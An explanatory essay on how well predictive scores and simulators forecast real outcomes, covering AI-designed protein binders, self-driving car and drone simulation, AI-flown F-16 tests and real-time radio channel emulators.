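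A typical design run uses three networks. A generator such as RFdiffusion proposes a backbone that fits against the target. A second network picks amino acids likely to fold into that backbone. The third, the predictor, takes the sequence, but not the intended shape, and predicts how binder and target fit together. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, which introduces a generator called Genie 3, counts a design as successful if AlphaFold 3 gives the whole complex a high confidence score, estimates an error below 1.5 ångströms somewhere between binder and target, and places the atoms within 2.5 ångströms of their designed positions on average. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, a little less than the width of most atoms.) The paper also warns that this filter passes many designs that don't bind.

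Most scores start from the predictor's own estimate of its errors. For every pair of amino acids, it outputs a distance e by which it expects to have misplaced one relative to the other. The score *ipSAE* takes an amino acid in one protein and averages

1 / (1 + (e/d)²)

over those amino acids in the other protein for which e is below a cut-off. It then keeps the highest average that any amino acid achieves. The length d grows with the number of amino acids in the average, and for 60 of them it is about 2.6 ångströms. An expected error of 1.5 ångströms then contributes 0.75, and one of 5 ångströms only 0.21. Designers often calculate the score in both directions and use the lower value.

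A high score means that the predictor has high confidence in where it places the binder. The formula does not measure attraction between the proteins, but the score is useful because proteins that fit together that neatly usually do stick in the structures the networks were trained on. The predictor can also be wrong. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes an antibody fragment that attached to the right spot on a coronavirus protein but in the wrong orientation. The team's own predictor had not detected the mistake. AlphaFold 3, released later, predicted the true orientation and would have led the team to reject the design.

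### How often do confident designs bind?

Before deep learning, generally fewer than 1% of designs bound to their targets, and for some targets fewer than 0.01%, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. Hit rates are now far higher. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports 10% to 100%, depending on the target, and *Latent-X* (2025) reports more than 90% for small ring-shaped peptides, with 30 to 100 designs tested per target. These figures are hard to compare because groups choose different targets and count success differently. In *ProtDBench*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) say that computed scores are hard to compare for similar reasons, and they propose a common test.

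In *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, Overath and colleagues (2025) compared the scores on the same 3,766 designs, which laboratories had already tested against 15 targets. They re-predicted every design with AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1, and extracted more than 200 measures from each prediction. The best single measure was ipSAE from AlphaFold 3. Its *average precision* was 1.4 times that of an older score that many designers used. To calculate average precision, one ranks the designs from highest score to lowest, notes at each true binder what fraction of the designs so far have bound, and averages these fractions. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets roughly the overall hit rate.

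The hit rate was low, with 391 of 3,532 designs (11%) binding in the part of the data that covers 13 of the targets. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that AlphaFold 3's score reached an average precision of 0.55 on this part, and that combining three newer predictors raised it to 0.66.

Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, then used that combination in a new experiment. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude models received written instructions and a computing budget. They chose where on each target to bind, ran open-source design tools, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and measured the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound. Among the designs the agents ranked first, 49% bound. Six of the targets had also been used in open competitions, in which teams submit designs and the same laboratory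 tests them.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2, an immune-cell receptor | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| VEGF-A, a growth factor for blood vessels | 54 of 90 (60%) | no competition |
| RBX1, part of a cell's protein-disposal system | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8, a regulator of muscle growth | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
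| Nipah virus glycoprotein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR, a receptor involved in many cancers | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH, an enzyme | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |
| BBF-14, itself a designed protein | 3 of 90 (3%) | no competition |
| MBP, a bacterial sugar-binding protein | 0 of 90 | no competition |

The comparison somewhat favours Claude, whose reading list included the results of four of these competitions, and the competition teams had different budgets and rules. The differences between targets are harder to dismiss, because if every design had a 27% chance of binding, the probability of 90 failures in a row would be less than one in a trillion.

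The scores helped rank designs for the same target, with an average precision of 0.52 compared with 0.31 for a random order, but they did not identify the targets for which the designs failed. Designs against MBP, BBF-14 and 15-PGDH had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, barely below the 0.72 for VEGF-A, where most designs bound. A known MBP binder stuck to the protein in the same test, so the problem was the designs rather than the test. Among designs that did bind, a higher score was only weakly associated with tighter binding.

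Part of the reason is that a filter's reliability depends on how common true binders are among the candidates. Suppose a filter passes 80% of true binders and 20% of the rest. If a quarter of the candidates for an easy target would bind, 57% of those that pass will bind. If only 1% would bind, as for a hard target, the same filter gives 4%. A designer facing a new target doesn't know whether it is easy or hard. Optimising the candidates against the filter's own score makes the problem worse, because it favours candidates that the score overrates (the optimiser's curse).

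Designs with familiar shapes also bound more often. Most designed binders are bundles of helices, and in the Claude experiment 28% of the helix bundles bound, compared with 13% of designs that contained other structures, although differences in targets and methods may explain some of the gap. Laboratories seldom make the designs that filters reject, so researchers know almost nothing about how many of those would have worked.

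Laboratory results contain errors too. Where both laboratories measured a design, they disagreed 11% of the time about whether it bound. They used different formats: one fixed the binder to a surface by itself, and the other attached it to part of an antibody. A weak signal can also come from a change in the liquid rather than from binding.

### What binding leaves open

Some designs fail because the binder cannot be produced. In the Claude experiment, one laboratory could not produce 61 of the 1,296 designs for which it returned a result. Other designs fold wrongly or clump together. *Evaluating zero-shot prediction of protein design success by AlphaFold, ESMFold, and ProteinMPNN* looked at 614 designed single proteins with known laboratory outcomes and found that confidence scores separated successes from failures only moderately well. Many failures scored better than successes. Designing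 for strong binding can also make clumping more likely, since a surface that sticks well to the target may stick to other copies of the binder.

It is harder for a protein to do its job than to fold. In research published in 2024, Sean Johnson and colleagues made more than 500 natural and AI-generated versions of two common, harmless enzymes and measured whether they worked. Many computed scores predicted activity poorly when used alone. Over three rounds, the team built a combined filter that raised the success rate by 50% to 150%, but they needed laboratory results on the same enzymes to find out which scores to combine.

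Cell therapies such as CAR-T are a further test, in which doctors give a patient's immune cells an artificial receptor that recognises cancer cells. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* re-analysed a competition with 11,984 designs for such receptors. The competition recorded whether cells produced each receptor, multiplied and functioned. The paper concludes that scores for structure and binding strength don't reliably predict which designs succeed, and that features learned from natural proteins add information, though which features matter depends on the context. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors*, which assessed 1,758 designed binding proteins, likewise says that designers have had little guidance on anything beyond binding.

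A protein that binds its target perfectly can still fail or do harm in the body. Pfizer's cholesterol-lowering antibody, bococizumab, bound its target and worked at first. Then about half of the patients in its trials formed antibodies against the drug, the effect faded in many of them, and Pfizer abandoned it in 2016. TGN1412, an antibody meant to calm the immune system, activated it instead in a 2006 trial in London. Six volunteers suffered organ failure from a dose 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. The antibody bound the same receptor in both species, but a type of immune cell that carries this receptor in humans lacks it in those monkeys. Both antibodies were engineered from natural ones, and a wholly new protein might provoke the immune system more or less than they did. Designed proteins can work in people. In 2022, South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built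 on a computer-designed protein particle.

Animal tests, the usual next step, require a binder that also sticks to the animal's version of the target. Of the 233 Claude binders tested on mouse proteins, 130 stuck to the mouse version. Shanehsazzadeh counted the amino acids that differ between the human and mouse targets where the binder touches them, but this count did not predict which binders would stick to both. Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that sequences are safe, but it is disputed whether a proof could cover reactions like these.

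### What a laboratory test costs

Laboratory tests of binding are quick and cheap. A commercial laboratory typically charges between one hundred and a few hundred dollars to make a small protein and measure its binding, and returns the result in a few weeks. Testing thirty designs takes about as long as testing one. In the Claude experiment, the computing budget for one target was $10,000, or $333 for each of the 30 designs delivered, so designing and scoring a protein may well have cost more than testing it.

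Suppose a test costs $200. With a hit rate of 1%, each binder costs $20,000 in tests on average, and a filter that raises the rate to 11% cuts this to about $1,800. Raising the rate from 27% to 40% saves only about $240 per binder. Structure predictors have therefore already provided most of the savings on easy targets, and a quantum-mechanical calculation that costs thousands of dollars per design would have to provide information that a $200 measurement can't. It might do so for an enzyme's reaction, or for a target like MBP where every design fails and nobody knows why.

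Of the later tests, safety studies in animals take months and can cost millions of dollars, and clinical trials take years. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. A reliable prediction of side effects or immune reactions would be far more useful than a better binding score. Overath and colleagues could compare binding scores on 3,766 tested designs, but only a handful of designed proteins have ever been given to patients, far too few to train or check a predictor of how patients will respond.

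## How well do simulated drives and flights predict real ones?

Developers of self-driving cars collect real results every day, whereas protein designers have hardly any results from patients to check their predictions against. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's self-driving company, reports that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, and billions more in simulation. Engineers can test a car in the same situation on a real road and in a simulator, then compare the results. In published comparisons, simulations tend to predict easy drives correctly but are less accurate in tight or unfamiliar situations, where they sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how well the car will drive.

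### What a driving simulator has to get right

The simulator needs a scene, including the shape of the road, its surface, the signs, the weather and the light. Errors in the scene are often omissions. A simulated street contains a lane closure or a school bus with flashing lights only if somebody recorded or thought to add one.

Other road users in a simulation have to react to the car under test. If they always make room for a merging car, the test is too easy, and if they never do, even a competent car will seem unable to merge.

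Simulated sensor data has to include the faults of real sensors. Low sun can blind a camera. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, picks up false echoes from spray and may get no echo from a dark, wet surface. A radar signal that bounces off a guard rail can make a car appear where there is none.

The simulated car also has to move like the real one. Tyre grip is the obvious difficulty, but there are smaller ones. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, gives the example of gear shifts, which a simulator may model badly. Urtasun runs Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks.

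Driving software must also work quickly, because a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. But a simulator can stop its clock while the software plans, so software that is far too slow for a real car can still pass. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) reports this problem with NAVSIM, a popular research benchmark, where software can score well even if it takes too long to plan or needs more memory than a typical car has.

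Researchers have studied these parts unevenly. Of the 235 studies of the sim-to-real gap in driving that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 105 dealt with sensing, 50 dealt with surrounding traffic, and only two modelled the timing of the computer.

### Four ways to build a simulated drive

The simplest method is *log replay*, in which the simulator plays back a recording of a real drive. The road, weather and sensor noise are real, but the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the software under test does. Suppose another car was 20 metres behind in the recording, and the software brakes 1 metre per second squared harder than the recorded driver did. After about six seconds the car behind hits the test car, and the simulator reports a crash that a real driver would have avoided.

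In a *hand-built simulator*, programmers model streets, vehicles and sensors much as they would for a video game. CARLA, a free simulator, appears in 45 of the 235 studies, more than any other. The tester can change anything and knows exactly where each pedestrian is, but the images look artificial.

Some simulators include a human driver. Associated Press' *How General Motors is simulating its way to autonomous driving* (2026) describes a 360-degree simulator near Detroit in which hundreds of volunteers have sat in real cars while researchers measured their eye movements, stress and sweating. GM plans to let drivers take their eyes off the road from 2028, so it needs to know how both the driver and the car respond. Volunteers know that nothing can hit them, which may change how they react. Only one of the 235 studies compared how people behave in a real vehicle with how they behave in virtual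 reality.

*Neural reconstruction* turns a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene that a program can render from new positions. One version, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small coloured blobs and adjusts them until the images match the recording. NVIDIA's AlpaSim uses neural rendering to draw new images after each action, which makes closed-loop tests possible. In a challenge that KE:SAI helps to organise, AlpaSim tests driving software on thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries and requires a new plan every tenth of a second. Reconstruction works best near the recorded route. Waymo reports that the images break down when the simulated car strays too far from it, because the cameras did not record those views.

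A *learned world model* fills such gaps by generating scenes that were never recorded. Waymo's is built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's scene generator, and produces both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can use it to simulate snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado or an elephant in the road. They can also rerun a real drive to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. Waymo says that long simulations are harder to keep stable, but that a more efficient version of the model helps.

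Waymo's announcement shows many examples but doesn't report how often the car behaves the same way in the world model as on the road. Nobody could measure this for the rarest scenes, because Waymo's cars have never encountered them and there is no real drive to compare. That is why the model draws on videos from outside the fleet. A simulated elephant, for example, may look plausible but reflect laser light incorrectly.

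### What a realism score measures

Waabi does publish a figure, and a very high one. Urtasun reports a realism score of 99.7% for the company's simulator, Waabi World. To calculate it, Waabi recreates a real drive in the simulator, runs the same version of the software in both, and compares the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

Running the same software through matched simulated and real situations is a good way to check a simulator. Urtasun points out that comparing overall statistics is much weaker, because a simulator can produce the right number of emergency stops for the wrong reasons. For example, a truck might brake for pedestrians that aren't there in the simulator and for scraps of tyre on the real motorway.

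The 99.7% is Waabi's own measurement, and Urtasun doesn't say how many drives it covers or what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance driven, the error for a truck that travels at 100 km/h for 20 seconds is 1.7 metres, which is 0.3% of 556 metres. An error of 1.7 metres along the lane is usually harmless. The same error sideways would put the truck in the next lane, since a truck 2.6 metres wide has about half a metre to spare on each side. An average over many uneventful drives is also weak evidence of accuracy in the few where the truck nearly hits something.

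KE:SAI gives an example of how judging software by its average distance from a human driver's recorded trajectory can mislead. The human drives at 100 km/h. Software that stays in the lane but slows to 70 km/h is 18.75 metres away on average. Software that swerves 1.8 metres to the right and leaves the road is only 0.9 metres away on average, so it scores better. AlpaSim therefore ignores this distance and penalises collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress.

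Image-quality scores are an even less direct measure of safety. In an image from a two-megapixel camera with a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian 40 metres away fills about 1,500 pixels, less than 0.1% of the image. A simulator that drew the street perfectly but the pedestrian badly could still get an excellent score for the whole image. More realistic clouds would raise the score without changing when the car brakes.

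To show that an error in the image matters, a researcher has to trace its effect on the car's behaviour and then on whether the car passes the test. Very few studies measure enough to do this. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the main measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Of the 235 studies, 107 measured sensor data but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 used more than one family, nine used at least three, and three used all four. Even those three may not have traced a sensor error through to a changed test result.

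About 76% of the studies tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, while 24% only measured it. The mapping covers peer-reviewed papers since 2018, so it leaves out companies' unpublished measurements. Lambertenghi and colleagues want a public collection of matched simulated and real tests that reports all four combinations of pass and fail.

### One small car, simulated and real

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) provide some of those combinations in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used a model car with a camera and a lidar sensor, and built a simulated copy of the car and its indoor track. They tested two kinds of driving software. An *end-to-end* system used one neural network, trained on 50 laps of real driving, to turn camera images directly into steering and throttle. A *modular* system found obstacles with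 lidar, planned a path around them and then followed it.

Each system drove in up to four settings. In the first, everything was simulated. In the second, a real car moved around the room but its software received simulated sensor data. In the third, *mixed reality*, the real car used its real sensors, with virtual objects added to their data. The fourth was fully real. The easy course had two obstacles on straight stretches, and the hard course had one on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room, with a busier background and a differently coloured floor. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

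| Software and course | Real car | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
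| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The simulated result matched the real one in half of these rows. On the hard course, the simulator predicted that a system would fail when it actually worked, and that another would succeed when it actually crashed or left its lane half the time. In the new room, it predicted success for the end-to-end system, which failed every real run.

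To find the cause, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, so that it no longer depended on its lidar. It then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The real failures had come from sensing errors that the simulated lidar didn't make.

Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car also travelled 30% farther than the real one. Its left turns were 45% too tight, although its right turns were only 14% off. In these tests, the motion errors affected the verdicts less than the sensor errors did. The software tracks the car's position and keeps correcting its course, which cancels out much of the motion error, but it does not correct in this way for an obstacle it has misplaced.

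The samples are small. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in both settings, all four failures on the hard course would occur in the real runs about 4% of the time by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the end-to-end system's five-to-nothing result. A single real run would be a poor check even on a perfect simulator, because the real car failed only half of its runs on an identical course, and two runs that each have a 50% chance of failing will disagree half the time.

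Mixed reality matched every real result in the table, but it needs the real car, the real room and cameras to track the car. It makes physical testing safer by working without real obstacles, but it can't run thousands of tests overnight.

### When simulators disagree

Developers who can't afford real tests might compare two simulators instead. In 2021, Markus Borg and colleagues ran the same pedestrian tests in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two simulators used in the car industry. The simulators differed in which tests revealed safety violations and in how the cars and pedestrians moved. Where they differed, at least one must have been wrong, but the comparison alone couldn't show which.

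Agreement between simulators doesn't show that their predictions are right, because simulators often share errors. Lambertenghi and colleagues discuss a method called digital siblings, which combines the predictions of several simulators. The researchers who developed it checked the combined predictions against a digital twin of a small car, but the twin is itself a simulator, so the check can't show how well the method predicts a real drive. In the experiment with the small car, the modular system would probably have passed in two simulators if both used clean lidar data.

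### Racing drones learn from real flights

A racing drone is harder to simulate than a model car because, at high speed, its propellers disturb the air in ways that are difficult to calculate. In 2023 the University of Zurich's *Swift* became the first autonomous drone to beat human champions at drone racing, winning 15 of 25 races against three of them.

Swift learned to fly by trial and error in simulation, but that alone wasn't enough. The researchers flew it on the real track, tracked it with precise external cameras and compared its motion with what the simulator predicted. The difference for a drone in state s with command u is

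r(s, u) = measured acceleration − simulated acceleration.

They fitted a model to these differences, added it to the simulator and trained Swift further in the corrected version. A second correction imitated the errors in the drone's estimate of its position. Those errors were partly random, so the simulator drew them from a fitted distribution. The method needed only a little flight data, but it is reliable only for flights similar to those that supplied the data. Swift was also not trained to recover from a crash, which human pilots do routinely.

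In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. The drone relied on a single forward-facing camera and its own motion sensors, and its controller had learned in simulation.

In 2021, Antonio Loquercio and colleagues trained a drone entirely in simulation and then, without further training, flew it through real forests, snow and ruined buildings at up to 40 km/h. The drone steered using a map of distances rather than a colour picture. Simulated and real trees look very different in a colour picture but much the same in a map of distances, so the simulator didn't need realistic bark or leaves. The researchers also added errors like those real cameras produce to the simulated distances.

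Another way to avoid corrections is to vary the simulated drone's weight, motors and drag at random during training, so that the real drone falls within the range. This usually makes the drone fly more slowly, because the controller has to be cautious enough for every drone in that range. The loss of speed may be worthwhile for a delivery drone, but a racing team would rather measure its own drone.

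### Fighter aircraft

AI fighter pilots also started in simulation. In a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI beat an experienced human pilot in all five simulated dogfights. According to The Washington Times (2024), the AI had not yet been trained to follow pilots' safety rules, so some of its winning manoeuvres might have been unacceptable in a real aircraft.

In December 2022, the developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 described in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The aircraft can imitate the handling of other types, and it carries safety pilots who can take over. It made 21 test flights for the project by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The flights ended with dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the developers changed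 more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* adds that they reprogrammed the AI almost daily.

Those changes show that the team kept revising its AI systems after training them in simulation. They don't measure the simulator's error, because they probably include new manoeuvres, safety limits and ordinary repairs as well as corrections for the simulator's mistakes. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called it critical to fly the AI systems "to validate the difference from the simulator to live flights." The team could update an AI with data from one flight and fly it again within hours.

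The flights are also evidence in simulation's favour. DARPA says the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the real dogfights, although who won them remains secret. The F-16 is easy to simulate in one respect, because the air force has measured how it flies for about fifty years.

More recent flights have relied less on simulated inputs. In April 2026, AI software guided by a live infrared sensor flew the X-62A on 27 interceptions of a real aircraft over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI had also flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, with a pilot on board who can take back control with a switch. Anduril's uncrewed YFQ-44A fighter has flown alongside crewed F-35s, but the company was still working towards a demonstration in which the two kinds of aircraft work as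 a team (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*).

The next goal is combat beyond visual range. The DARPA manager in charge said in July that many hard questions remained about how well AI would perform there and how far people could trust it. A simulator can calculate well how two aircraft move, which determines much of the outcome of a close dogfight, but long-range combat depends more on what each side's sensors detect, on jamming and on an opponent trying to be unpredictable.

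### Delayed and broken links

A simulator for a vehicle that a person steers remotely has to include the delays in the radio link. When a drone is controlled through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the pilot and the command takes another quarter of a second to reach the drone, plus processing time.

Even a simple steering task shows what this does. Let x be a car's distance from the middle of its lane, and suppose that the remote driver steers back at a rate proportional to the distance on the screen, which is out of date by a delay τ:

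dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ).

If k is 2 per second, the car returns smoothly to the middle as long as the delay is below about 0.18 seconds. With a longer delay it overshoots and swings from side to side. If the delay exceeds 0.79 seconds, each swing is larger than the last. If the real link's delay averaged 0.15 seconds but sometimes rose to one second, a simulator with a constant delay of 0.15 seconds would still show smooth driving.

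Simulating lost messages poses a similar problem. Suppose the link carries 20 commands a second and loses 1% of them. If the simulator drops each command independently, the chance of losing any given ten in a row is 1 in 10²⁰. On a real street, losses come in clumps, for instance when the car passes behind a building. The same 1% could mean a half-second blackout every 50 seconds, and at 50 km/h the car travels seven metres during each one. Engineers can test for this by recording a real link and replaying its gaps in the simulator.

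The people at the other end of the link can cause delays too. Waymo's cars drive themselves but can ask a remote worker for confirmation when they are unsure. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said afterwards that its cars could handle dark traffic lights and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But it said so many cars had asked for confirmation at once that replies came late, and stationary cars added to the congestion. A simulation of one car at one dark junction would not reproduce this queue, which forms when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 90 arrive, for example, 600 cars will be waiting after 20 minutes, and the last will wait ten minutes for a reply.

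### A good safety record and a stubborn fault

Simulation is central to how Waymo tests its software. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues reported that over 56.7 million driverless miles, the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities. The researchers work for Waymo, but crashes on public roads are harder to misjudge than simulated ones. It is unclear how much simulation contributed to this record, because Waymo also tests on closed tracks and on roads with a human at the wheel. The record does show that a developer can rely heavily on an imperfect simulator and still produce a safe car.

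The same fleet has had trouble with school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In October 2025, the road-safety regulator NHTSA began investigating after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one. In a letter published by NHTSA, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five violations after Waymo said on 5 November that software updates were in place. Waymo told the regulator that it had finished updating all affected cars on 17 November. In December it announced a formal recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed by then that its recent fixes were sufficient.

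Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally after the recall. The Austin district had recorded 23 illegal passes by late January 2026, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026), and another followed in March. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The inquiry has not reached a finding, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

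Nobody outside Waymo appears to know what its simulations of the fix showed. If the updated software passed simulated encounters with school buses, the simulations gave false confidence. They may instead never have included the situations that caused the trouble. NHTSA describes cars that first slowed or stopped and then drove on, so at least some had probably detected something. A more realistic simulated image of a bus might not have exposed a mistake about when to move off again. On the other hand, The Verge reports that Waymo's safety chief told a Senate hearing that the company was collecting data with the district on different lighting patterns and conditions. This suggests that its existing data did not cover them well enough.

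In one of the Austin incidents, six vehicles in all drove past the stopped bus, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. A simulator in which all the other vehicles obey the law would not have reproduced that traffic.

According to The Daily Perspective's *When Training Fails* (2026), Waymo's cars were still passing stopped school buses after the company tested them with real Austin school buses in December 2025. A test with a real bus gets the lights, stop arm and reflections right, but it covers only the situations that the testers set up.

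## Why are systems that process signals in real time hard to test in simulation?

A driving simulator can pause its clock while the car's software plans, but a real radio connected to a simulator keeps transmitting and needs its next input on time. If the simulator takes too long to calculate that input, engineers have to leave out some of the physics until the calculation is fast enough. This affects tests of neural networks that decode phone signals or identify unknown transmissions, as well as tests of radar and sonar.

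### Three ways to test a receiver

Engineers can run the receiver's software offline on *recorded signals*. These contain real noise and the faults of the radio that recorded them, but a recording can't respond if the receiver requests a frequency change. A simulation of both ends of the link can respond, but if it runs slower than real time, it doesn't test whether the receiver keeps up. For a hardware-in-the-loop test at full speed, engineers connect real radios by cable to a *channel emulator*, which alters each signal as the surroundings would and passes it on.

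| Fault | Recorded signals | Slowed-down simulation | Real radios on an emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output comes too late | hidden | hidden | visible |
| Clocks drift apart | visible if it happened during recording | visible if modelled | visible |
| Too many signals for the processor | hidden | can be estimated | visible |
| Interference from other transmitters | visible if recorded | visible if modelled | visible if the tester adds it |

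Clock drift is easy to overlook in software. Every radio has its own clock, and no two run at exactly the same rate. If two clocks differ by 10 parts per million, a receiver that takes 100 million samples a second gains or loses 1,000 samples a second relative to the sender. At a radio frequency of 3.3 GHz, the same difference shifts the signal by 33 kHz, which is more than the 30 kHz between neighbouring subcarriers in a common type of 5G signal. Receivers correct for these effects, but a simulation that runs the sender and receiver on one clock doesn't test the correction.

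Connecting radio equipment by cable in a lab test bypasses the antennas and excludes signals from the surroundings. DeLude, Driscoll and colleagues (2024) say in *Real-time Digital RF Emulation* that engineers still prefer field tests, although these are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. To repeat a test of an airborne radar exactly, pilots would have to fly the same paths in the same atmospheric conditions.

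### Ten nanoseconds per sample

A radio signal reaches the receiver directly and as echoes from walls, vehicles and the ground. The emulator adds up delayed copies of what the sender transmitted:

y[n] = Σ bᵢ · x[n − dᵢ],

where x is the transmitted signal, n counts the samples, dᵢ is the delay of echo i, and bᵢ is a complex number that sets the echo's strength and phase. Each echo therefore takes one complex multiplication per sample.

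A signal 100 MHz wide needs 100 million complex samples a second, or one every 10 nanoseconds. With 64 transmitting antennas, 64 receiving antennas and 20 echoes between each pair, the emulator has to perform

64 × 64 × 20 × 10⁸ ≈ 8.2×10¹²

complex multiplications a second, each made up of three or four ordinary ones. A few modern graphics processors could do that much arithmetic, but they work best on large batches, and here the results have to come out in a steady stream with little delay.

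DARPA built a larger emulator, described in Microwave Journal's *Colosseum*, for a contest in which AI-controlled radios had to share the airwaves. The machine connects 256 transmitters to 256 receivers at 100 million samples a second, which takes about three times as many multiplications as the example. To make this feasible, the designers allowed only four echoes per link, although standard models for testing phones have up to nine. They spread the work over 64 programmable chips. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Forklift Ballet*, the machine can draw 92 kilowatts.

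Moving the data between chips adds a delay of about 15 microseconds. Many communication systems can tolerate a constant delay like this, but a radar measures distance by timing echoes. A target 150 metres away returns an echo after one microsecond, so an emulator with this delay couldn't imitate anything closer than 2.25 kilometres.

Smaller emulators also have to approximate. *xCHEM* (Saeizadeh, Gemmi and colleagues, 2026) describes one for six links, built from a single commercial software radio. It can delay an echo only in whole steps of 4.07 nanoseconds, so it rounds the length of every path to the nearest 1.2 metres.

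Some methods do the calculation with less computing. *A Novel Non-Stationary Channel Emulator for 6G MIMO Wireless Channels* (2025) describes an emulator that splits blocks of signal into their frequencies and multiplies each frequency by a single number. This takes little more than one multiplication per link and sample, however many echoes there are, plus the work of converting the blocks. But the emulator has to wait for a block to fill, and 1,024 samples take 10 microseconds to arrive.

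The amount of computation grows faster when many objects reflect signals to one another. In the usual method, each of N objects sends a signal to every other object, and each of those signals combines everything the object has received, so the work grows as N³. For 200 objects, DeLude and colleagues count 507 million operations per sample. At 2.5 billion samples a second, a rate they use in another example, that would be 1.3×10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the speed of an exascale supercomputer. They reduce the work about a hundredfold by assuming that a reflection's strength is the product of two factors, one for the incoming direction and one for the outgoing direction. Each object can then combine its incoming signals once and reuse the result for every outgoing signal.

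None of this work determines where the echoes come from. Engineers often use *ray tracing* for this, which follows radio waves through a three-dimensional model of the surroundings. *Road to 6G Digital Twin Networks* (2025) reports that ray tracing took an average of 0.07 seconds per position, with an error of 8.1 decibels in how much the signal weakens as it travels, or a factor of about six in power. Calibration against measurements reduced the error to 5 decibels, a factor of about three, but the calculation then took 0.68 seconds.

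A car travelling at 54 km/h moves half the wavelength of a 6 GHz signal in less than two milliseconds, which can be enough to turn a strong signal into a weak one. If every route is fixed, engineers can trace the rays in advance and let the emulator update the phases in between. This works less well when the system under test decides where a drone flies next.

### From synthetic signals to real ones

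Learned systems have a further problem, because their training signals may also be simulated. *CorteXforge* (Joly, Cardoso and Gorce, 2026) trained a neural network to recognise 24 types of *modulation*, the pattern by which a radio wave carries data. The network was right 61.4% of the time on a widely used synthetic dataset, but only 23.2% of the time on signals sent through the air between real radios. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

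The two averages aren't strictly comparable, since the datasets may contain different shares of weak signals. But noise can't be the main cause of the drop, because the network got more than 90% of strong synthetic signals right, while its accuracy on real signals didn't clearly improve as they got stronger. Part of the drop may come from settings like the symbol rate, which a simulator could easily have matched, but amplifier distortion, unsteady oscillators and echoes are harder to match. The real signals may even have been easier than usual, because they were all recorded in one shielded room with almost no outside interference.

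The synthetic training still helped when Joly and colleagues had few real signals to train on. A network that had started with synthetic signals did better than one that had not. However, *Sub-6 GHz Over-the-Air AMC via Curriculum Fine-Tuned CNN-Transformers* (2026) reports that most published accuracy figures for such classifiers still come from synthetic or cabled signals.

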